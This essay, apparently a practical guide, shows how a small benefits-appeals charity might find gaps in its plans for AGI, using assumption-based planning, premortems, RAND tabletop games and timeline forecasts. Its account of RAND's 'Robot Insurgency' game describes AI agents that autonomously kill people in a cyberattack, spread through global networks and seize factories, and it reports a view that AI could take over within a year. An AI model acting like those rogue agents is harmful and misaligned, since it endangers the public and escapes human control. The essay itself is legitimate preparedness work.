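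Kasten also warns that an organisation can start too early. If it announces a crisis and is wrong, it damages the credibility of everyone else who is worried about AI. But he thinks fear of this will make most people start too late, so he tells them not to worry about it too much.

Several readers objected that the time to act was now, and that people should push for good policies straight away instead of preparing for a crisis. One reply was that governments were not yet treating AI as they had treated the attack on Pearl Harbor or the launch of Sputnik. Another was that people should do both, because at least one bigger shock was probably still to come. The second reply seems right for any preparation that is useful with or without a crisis. For example, a well-drafted bill can go to a legislator this year and still be ready if a crisis comes later.

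Kasten's history is better evidence that people use prepared answers than that those answers are good. He points out that the American government also chose an enemy after 2001 on the basis of past conflicts, and went to war in Iraq. He doesn't look for crises in which careful preparations turned out to be useless.

### Starting from existing plans

The charity's staff have been asking what they would do with the agent, but their clients can buy it too. In its three-year plan, the charity assumes that people will keep coming for help because they can't write their own appeals, even though many of them can do so with the agent for £2 an appeal.

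Assumption-Based Planning is designed to find this sort of gap. Researchers at RAND developed it while helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating from trends, which are a poor guide in very uncertain times, such as the years after the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from something an organisation can know, the assumptions behind its present plans. It defines an assumption as an assertion about a characteristic of the future that underlies those plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it were false.

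The method has five steps. First, planners identify the important assumptions, usually from documents, interviews and observation, because few organisations write them all down. Second, they look for plausible events that would break each assumption within the planning period. Third, they define "signposts", observable signs that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. Fourth, they plan "shaping actions", which are meant to protect an assumption, or to make it fail if that would be welcome. Fifth, they plan "hedging actions", which prepare the organisation in case an assumption fails.

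The charity can do little to stop people from buying the agent, so it has few shaping actions. A good signpost would be a drop in new clients with simple cases. As a hedge, the charity could train more staff to represent clients at hearings, where people may still want a human beside them.

Hedging closely resembles asking an "if AGI arrived" question. Planners treat an assumption's failure as certain, though it is only plausible, and rethink their plans. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a realistic world in which the assumption has failed and exploring it. Unlike in an "if AGI arrived" question, the hypothetical in Assumption-Based Planning comes from a weakness in the plan, so planners are less likely to spend time on a future that doesn't affect them.

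RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. Shell's "three miracles" were good examples. But the method requires a plan, preferably a mature one with a real budget, because people planning without limits haven't had to make the trade-offs that reveal their assumptions. Staff who searched the charity's three-year plan for assumptions could easily have overlooked the missing budget rule.

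There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. The Army found it useful, but that doesn't show that its plans improved.

### Writing the scenario forward

A list of first actions can also miss problems that come later. Suppose the agent writes 300 appeals for the charity in the first month. Other charities do the same, thousands of people appeal on their own, and the appeals tribunal falls a year behind. Clients who would have won their money in the spring are still waiting at Christmas and can't pay their rent. The charity needs a hardship fund, but its staff wouldn't have discovered this by listing only what they would do on Monday.

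In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, known for its narrative forecast *AI 2027*, recommends testing a policy by writing a scenario step by step. The scenario's writer supposes that a government adopts the policy, then keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their own interests. For instance, officials who receive thousands of AI-written appeals have good reason to get an AI of their own. If nobody can write a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems, the policy probably has a flaw. A plausible story doesn't prove that a policy is good, but the group thinks every proposal should at least have one.

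The group found a gap in its own plans this way. In a scenario it was writing, it wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either reached "superhuman coder" AI. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying that both sides were complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. It also changed its policy priorities in the present.

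They might have found the same gap by asking what the agreement needed, as the charity does with its actions. But writing forward forces people to explain how each step leads to the next. It can also help them see that a familiar policy doesn't fit the scenario. Governments might respond to mass unemployment with retraining, as they have before, but AGI could also do many of the jobs people retrained for. A law that makes AI companies pay for harm might prevent some risky products but do little to stop a company racing a Chinese rival. The group accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger package.

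Forward writing has drawbacks, several of which the AI Futures Project acknowledges. A story follows one path and doesn't show which parts its author is sure about. Readers may argue over minor details, and the author may grow too confident in a future because it has become easy to imagine. The group therefore advises people to write several scenarios and look for policies that would work in many of them. A reader objected that some political leaders act out of ego or on a whim, so a story in which everybody follows their incentives can be wrong about what they will do.

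The writing needn't take long. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a workshop template, gives each person 75 minutes, with 35 for the run-up to AGI and 40 for what follows. It is a forecasting exercise, in which participants write their best guess about the future. The charity's staff start from the assumption that AGI has arrived, so they can skip the run-up and write a page on what happens over the following year.

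### Supposing that the plan has failed

The charity might now have a plan to buy the agent. It could test that plan with a *premortem*, in which people suppose that the plan has already failed and list the reasons. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which people say what might go wrong.

Each person writes down reasons alone, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are on a list. Afterwards, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

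In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's case of a team developing software for military planners. A member who had been silent until then said the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

The charity's staff might imagine that it is January 2028 and the agent has badly harmed some of their clients. One of them might write that the senior caseworker found nothing wrong with the first hundred appeals and stopped reading the rest. The staff already knew they needed someone to check appeals, but they hadn't considered that the checker might get bored.

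A group needs a plan before it can run a premortem, so a group without one should first list its initial actions. A premortem is also a poor way to find missed opportunities. If the charity could use the agent to help ten times as many people but has no way to reach them, nobody will find that gap by explaining an imagined disaster.

### What the experiments found

An "if AGI arrived" question and a premortem both ask people to treat something uncertain as if it had happened. Psychologists call this *prospective hindsight*. The evidence usually cited for it is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein's article, the paper showed that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

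The paper's finding was more modest, as Collins points out. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons. The result is a fair argument for telling staff that AGI "arrived on Friday" rather than that it might arrive, but it doesn't show that their answers will be 30 per cent more accurate.

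In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Their abstract appeared in the *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* of ISCRAM's crisis management conference. Some participants critiqued the plan, some listed pros and cons, some listed only cons, some did a premortem, and a baseline group did none of these. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than any other method. According to Collins, the effect was about twice that of listing pros and cons or only cons. When participants then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

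This experiment measured how confident people felt, and lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than they thought. Klein was also testing a technique he had promoted. Keysor and colleagues, including Veinott, later found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a plan for a computer security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. That sample is too small to show that the two work equally well.

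A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff comes closer to testing whether people find real gaps. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and improve the plan, using either brainstorming or a premortem. Experts scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes. They were also better at finding unexpected problems that had occurred in the historical project the plan was based on.

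Another experiment measured what people did afterwards. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six short field exercises, using a premortem for half and a standard military method for the other half. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to AGI, where planners lack the experience engineers have with how fuses fail and the quick feedback cadets get on their plans.

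*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a study with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports the most worrying result for anyone looking for planning gaps. In three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did a premortem were no more likely than others to take action to improve their results.

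The charity can allow for this when it writes its gap records. If someone gives "the benefits office ignored our letters" as a reason for failure, the group should ask what the charity itself was missing. The charity can't make officials answer letters, but it can record that none of its staff know anyone at the benefits office.

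## Running the question as a group exercise

The charity's staff have worked mostly from written lists, and people writing lists can make plans for each other's time without asking. The casework manager wants the senior caseworker to spend four weeks checking the agent's appeals, but the director wants the same person to spend February training the two juniors. Either plan would work on its own, and the three of them notice the conflict only when they have to agree on who does what on Monday morning.

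A *tabletop exercise* is a facilitated discussion in which people take assigned roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. Because they have to decide together, they find out where their assumptions conflict and which decisions nobody is responsible for.

RAND's *Two Moonshots* game shows how assumptions can conflict. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the US government for help because its system has passed what the company considers the threshold for AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of the game in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that would have bypassed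 the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how they defined AGI, but a president who consulted only one player would have heard a coherent plan and might never have learned this.

Decisions that nobody was responsible for came up in a game that RAND ran six times in 1995, about attacks on computer networks during a conflict with Iran. The players were senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that they widely agreed the government first had to put someone in charge. That person would need to work in the president's executive office, because nobody lower down could coordinate so many agencies.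 The charity has the same problem on a smaller scale when nobody knows who may change its budget.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy after the Cold War. More than 200 officials, military officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists took part in four series of exercises. Groups of 6 to 12 advised an imaginary president at three points in a crisis, writing a memo each time (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993, *"The Day After..." Study*). On "the day of", a critical change upset the nuclear balance. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The players then went back months or years to "the day before" and considered what the government could do now to make the crisis less likely or less damaging.

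The researchers had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only the experts who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, but the runs might have differed in ways that made them hard to compare.

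Results from a scripted crisis are easier to compare across groups, but the players don't find out whether their decisions would have worked, because the second turn is the same whatever they chose in the first.

The nuclear exercises exposed weaknesses in existing plans. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States spent months gathering troops and aircraft in the region. Planners who drew on this experience were relying on an opponent who couldn't strike the forces as they gathered. Most players thought the plans were seriously deficient against an enemy with even a small nuclear arsenal, because that enemy could attack during the buildup.

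RAND now uses a shorter version for AGI. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The players' combined time was more than 1,400 hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour games for 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In many games, the players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate real officials. The games are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today.

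An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it goes in an unexpected direction. The players receive another briefing and decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. Some sessions finish with backcasting. A notetaker records the discussion throughout.

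RAND keeps the games short so that it can run them many times with different kinds of people. Its researchers expect government policy on AGI to develop through crises more than through laws passed in advance, so they want to know what officials would look for in a crisis and fail to find.

### A cyberattack with no known author

The *Robot Insurgency* scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled systems, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks.

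A week later in the game, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players have to decide how to respond.

RAND ran this game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. Officials filled only one of the twelve places in the third group but every place in the fourth.

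In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If they thought it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

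The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could antagonise a country whose help it would need a week later. But the players found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

### From notes to a list of gaps

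The notetakers listen for three things. *Key issues* are the judgements on which players' decisions depend, *capabilities* are things players wish they could do, and *playbooks* are plans they wish somebody had already written. The notetakers also record needs that players imply but don't state. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the games choose the most important items from the notes on all the runs. For Robot Insurgency, they listed seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

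One of these gaps emerged when players in all four runs wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The analysts recorded a key issue (what options exist for shutting down particular systems), a capability (carrying out a targeted shutdown with the companies that build and run the machines) and a playbook for doing so without catastrophic harm to the public.

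Two of the groups worked backwards to what the government might have done earlier, and discussed requiring shutdown switches in many kinds of product. This raised worries about security and civil rights, and about whether so many companies could be persuaded to cooperate. A proposal that sounds obvious during a crisis can look much harder when people have to explain how they would have carried it out.

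Some gaps came up in only one run. All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and the public. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks, so the government might have no safe way to contact anyone. The other groups' plans depended on those networks too. This is a good reason to run a game more than once with different people, even if the first session seems to go well.

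The analysts also kept disagreements on the list. Players in two runs wanted a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might have to help destroy dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. An organisation can record an undecided question like this as a gap without settling it during the session.

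The lists show what players wanted, but nobody has yet shown that having those things would help. Smith and colleagues suggest running the game again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or who have a draft playbook to criticise. The charity could similarly replay its scenario with a second qualified checker. If the backlog still doesn't shrink, the shortage of checkers wasn't the main problem.

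### Games about jobs and the economy

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in November 2026, reports findings from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society worked through two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The paper concludes that AGI could disrupt the economy and society faster than any of the government's present tools could handle. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets.

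As in Robot Insurgency, the researchers collected key issues, capabilities and playbooks. This time the players had to prepare for a period in which the economy might become unstable, institutions lose public support and people lose technical control of AI. If a government prepared for only one of these problems, the others could disrupt its plans. For example, a sound plan for supporting unemployed workers would be hard to carry out if the public no longer trusted the officials running it.

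Players from different sectors thought the government's existing safety nets wouldn't be enough. Their agreement is some evidence about the safety nets, but not that mass unemployment is coming, because the scenarios begin with AI causing severe economic disruption.

The charity is part of the safety net, but its staff have been planning to write more appeals, which people need only after officials turn down their claims. If several local employers replaced their office staff with AI in the same month, the charity would face a queue of people who had never claimed a benefit and didn't know where to start. An agent that writes excellent appeals wouldn't be much use to them at first. The charity might need a simple guide to making a claim and a way to spot the people who can't wait for their first payment.

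### What the games can't show

When using the original method, Millot and colleagues chose their participants deliberately and did not claim that the findings were statistically meaningful, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. The AGI games can support a similar claim at most, because Girven's 52 runs covered nine scenarios, an average of about six runs each, and RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion.

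RAND's choice of whom to invite also affected what the games found. For Robot Insurgency, the team looked for officials from agencies concerned with AI or national security, then added people recommended by earlier invitees and RAND's own experts. This is a sensible way to find people who might handle a real crisis, but officials who think AGI is nonsense may be less likely to spend two hours on a game about it. The players' views therefore can't be taken as the views of the whole government.

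The script can influence the results even more directly. Smith and colleagues give the need to identify the attacker as a main finding, but the scenario had withheld the attacker's identity, so players were likely to ask for it. The more useful finding is that the possible answers would call for incompatible responses to China, which was less predictable. Readers of such a game's findings should check which of them the designers had more or less written into the scenario.

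The results also depend on the analysts, who decide which parts of several hours of discussion to call key issues. Another team might choose differently from the same notes. Players can check the analysts' choices to some extent if someone reads the list back to them before they leave.

People may also become more worried simply because they have spent time on a frightening scenario. In the 1995 games, players took attacks on computer networks more seriously as the exercise went on, and Molander and colleagues noticed the same change in themselves. Their research brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), accepts that commercial developers might fix the weaknesses without a government programme. The players may have learned something true about the threat, but nobody compared them with a group that spent the same hours hearing reasons to be calm.

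No rogue AI has carried out the attack in Robot Insurgency, so nobody can compare the players' decisions with what officials would really do. Girven says the games are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict anything. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open whether people who have played are better prepared than people who haven't.

### AI companies prepare for public anger

In October 2026, Axios reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range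 of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and would move fast to shut AI down after a catastrophe. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because Congress might not understand the technology, the economy had come to depend on investment in AI, and anyone could already download many capable models. The companies responded mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation couldn't pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

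This question differs from "What if AGI arrived?" because it starts with harm that existing AI might cause and doesn't require AGI. It also exposes different gaps. An executive who rehearses a revolt may find that the company has no allies on an important committee or no draft law to offer. To learn whether the company could stop its own agents from attacking a bank, the executive would have to start the exercise before the attack. Companies may well run that exercise too, but Curi doesn't describe it.

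Kasten advised AI policy organisations to have proposals ready before a crisis, and companies are evidently doing so. The companies' proposals will reflect their interests, and may be the only detailed ones available if regulators and campaigners haven't prepared any.

The charity can borrow the idea of a failure followed by public anger. In its scenario so far, the agent works well nine times out of ten, and the staff haven't asked what they would do if newspapers reported one of the failures.

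### Designing a session

The charity can use RAND's format without simulating a government. It has twelve staff, and it could also invite the treasurer and another trustee, because the staff have already found that they don't know who can change the budget. That makes fourteen people. A two-hour session might run like this:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator reads out the condition: the £2 agent went on sale on Friday 29 January 2027. Players may ask what it says, but they don't debate whether it will happen |
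| 10–50 | Turn one, Monday 1 February. Players agree on the charity's first actions and who will do each |
| 50–85 | Turn two, a week later. The appeals tribunal has found invented medical evidence in appeals written by the agent. The charity has already sent 60 |
| 85–110 | Players go back to the present and list what they wish they had done |
| 110–120 | The notetaker reads out the gaps and players correct them |

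In the second turn, the senior caseworker might want to withdraw all 60 appeals immediately. The casework manager objects that some clients would then miss their deadlines and lose the right to appeal. The director wants to call the insurer before anyone calls a client. All three have a point, but none of them knows who has the authority to decide. The notetaker records that the charity has no rule about who can decide to stop using an AI tool, or what happens to unfinished cases when the charity stops using one.

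RAND gives some groups government roles and asks others to draw on their own experience. When an organisation is looking for gaps in its own plans, participants should mostly play themselves. A finance manager who plays the director, for example, won't discover that the finance manager can't approve a payment. It still helps to have one or two people represent outsiders, such as a client whose appeal contains false evidence. The facilitator can also say that the director is on a long flight during the first turn, to test whether anyone else can make a decision.

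**Briefings.** Players need to know enough about AI to understand the condition, and the charity may not have an expert. A one-page briefing can cover what the agent does, what it costs and how it tends to fail. Whoever presents it should answer questions about the scenario without recommending a response, or the players may simply adopt the presenter's plan.

Two hours is enough for one scenario and a few decisions, but a longer event can cover more futures. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives received a background paper in advance. They considered five scenarios, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody could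 control. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The recommendations from the Ottawa workshop were broad, such as building checks and balances so that no single person or group could exploit AI for its own advantage. The players in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, wanted a list of equipment to unplug. This doesn't mean the workshop went badly, since its aim was to explore many possible futures. But an organisation looking for gaps in its plans will usually learn more from a single scenario that forces it to make decisions.

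Other formats take even longer. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* adapts Assumption-Based Planning to a tabletop exercise for comparing different ways of organising a military command. The exercise has a preparation session, followed by one or two days of discussion among 12 to 24 people. A large company might want something similar before reorganising itself around AI, but a charity with twelve staff would have to stop all its other work for a day or two.

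**Who to invite.** RAND mixed policymakers who understood AI with others who were interested but not technical, and it scheduled games only when it expected at least ten people from varied backgrounds. The charity should include both the people who would make the decisions and those who would carry them out. For example, the receptionist may be the only one who knows that the phone system can't handle 60 worried clients calling on the same morning.

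The facilitator shouldn't be the director, since staff may be reluctant to tell their boss that a plan won't work. The facilitator's main job is to turn vague answers into decisions. If someone says "We'd get legal advice," the facilitator asks from whom, who would pay and whether the lawyer would answer on a Monday morning. Somebody else should take notes on what players take for granted as well as what they request. For example, if four people mention "our lawyer" but nobody can name the lawyer, the charity probably doesn't have one.

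### Signs of a bad session

A good facilitator can often rescue a session that has started to go wrong:

| What the facilitator notices | What may be happening | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Players argue about whether an appeal could really cost £2 | They are judging a forecast instead of using a condition | Change the price to £5 and ask which decisions would change |
| Everyone agrees with the director | The director spoke first | Have everyone write down a decision before anyone speaks |
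| The main action is to set up a working group | Players are putting off the decision | Ask what each person would do by five o'clock on Monday |
| Players keep solving problems with money or staff they don't have | They have forgotten that the charity hasn't changed | Ask them to produce the bank balance or the name |
| The gaps are all things the government should fix | Players have stopped looking at their own plans | Ask what the charity would do if the government did nothing |
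| The gaps match last year's rejected budget requests | People are using the exercise to ask again | Ask which decision in the scenario fails without each item |

A session may also find no gaps, either because the charity is well prepared or because the scenario is too easy. The facilitator can make the scenario harder by removing the senior caseworker, halving the time for each decision or moving the tribunal's discovery to the first day. If the staff still know who would act and can show that they have what they need, they can reasonably move on to another scenario.

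## Choosing which gaps to close, and how this compares with planning from forecasts

At the end of a two-hour session on the £2 agent, the charity's notetaker might read out fifteen gaps. The budget rule would take an hour of the trustees' time. Training the two juniors to check appeals would cost £40,000, mostly in casework they couldn't do while training. A service for people who have never claimed a benefit would cost £300,000, half the charity's annual spending. The trustees can't pay for everything, and several of them want to know how soon AGI is coming before they pay for anything.

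### Planning from a forecast

To plan from a forecast, the trustees would estimate how likely AGI is to arrive by a certain date and how each of their possible plans would turn out if it did and if it didn't. They would weight the outcomes by their probabilities and choose the plan with the best expected result. Suppose they are comparing two plans, with the outcomes in thousands of pounds:

| Plan | AGI arrives by 2030 | It doesn't |
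|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | −400 | 0 |
| Rebuild the service around AI | +100 | −150 |

A trustee who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10 per cent expects the charity to lose £40,000 by carrying on and £125,000 by rebuilding, so it should carry on. At 50 per cent, the expected loss is £200,000 from carrying on and £25,000 from rebuilding, so it should rebuild. Rebuilding becomes the better plan above about 23 per cent.

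This is a sensible way to choose between two plans, and it doesn't require anyone to commit to a single year. But it only compares plans the trustees have already thought of. They could compare "carry on" with "rebuild" and still not notice that the charity has no rule about who can move money.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in governments. Under the usual approach, which it calls "predict-then-act", officials rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, so the ranking was good, but officials had prepared for flu and hadn't allowed for a disease that people could spread before they had symptoms, a gap that a more accurate probability wouldn't have closed.

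Ranking can also remove a threat before anyone has thought about it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such rules exclude new and uncertain risks like those from advanced AI.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

A trustee who looks up the date of AGI will find answers from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range comes from the questions.

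*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave the same chance by 2116.

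Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their RAND study, say the 2116 estimate covers economic deployment as well as capability. But both survey questions told people to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Some people may have thought about adoption anyway. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

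A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some researchers were asked for the chance of machines doing every task within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 34 years. Others were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and their answers put the 50 per cent mark only 17 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two results because nobody knows which is more accurate.

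A single median year leaves out all of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead. The surveyed experts thought there was a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Two points are less convenient for a trustee who wants one date, but they are much closer to what the experts said.

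More recent forecasts use other definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a standing panel about an AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do this on at least 90 per cent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

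The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The definition of AGI is also much stricter than the charity's scenario requires, since that scenario only involves an AI that can do benefits casework.

Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, whose work on scenarios the charity has already borrowed, forecasts several milestones in AI research, including the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave three forecasts for this milestone, all assuming that companies would go as fast as they could. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November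 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 10 per cent date was June 2027 and his 90 per cent date was October 2070, 43 years later.

In November the group revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Less than three months before this revision, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of that year.

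The table shows how far some median forecasts have moved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the earlier date for the automated coder. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, uses a test for AGI that is easier to pass than many common definitions.

| What people were forecasting | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (Grace and colleagues) | 2060, asked in 2022 | 2047, asked in 2023 |
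| Machines can do every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | 2164, asked in 2022 | 2116, asked in 2023 |
| AGI on Metaculus (Sarma and colleagues) | about 2070, in 2020 | about 2033, in early 2026 |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's forecast (Kokotajlo and colleagues; Lifland and colleagues) | late 2029, around the start of 2026 | November 2027, in August 2026 |

All of these dates moved earlier, but people still disagree about how much the latest evidence should move them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also reports that many people are skeptical.

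*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is one of the more detailed skeptical replies. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress in AI research, so its estimate doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where good data is harder to collect. He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up, because Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments at the same time. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported doing their own work up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to avoid going back to an older model. He calculates that this implies a gain of about 1.3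 times on the same assumptions.

Tadepalli's argument is a good reason not to treat 2027 as settled, but a weaker reason to return to the old dates, because forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of events. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI systems helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

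Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The charity could reasonably expect a £2 agent sooner than it did before without also expecting half the town to be out of work sooner. Even the change to its estimate for the agent should be modest, since 18 months is a short record and many forecasters have already moved their dates.

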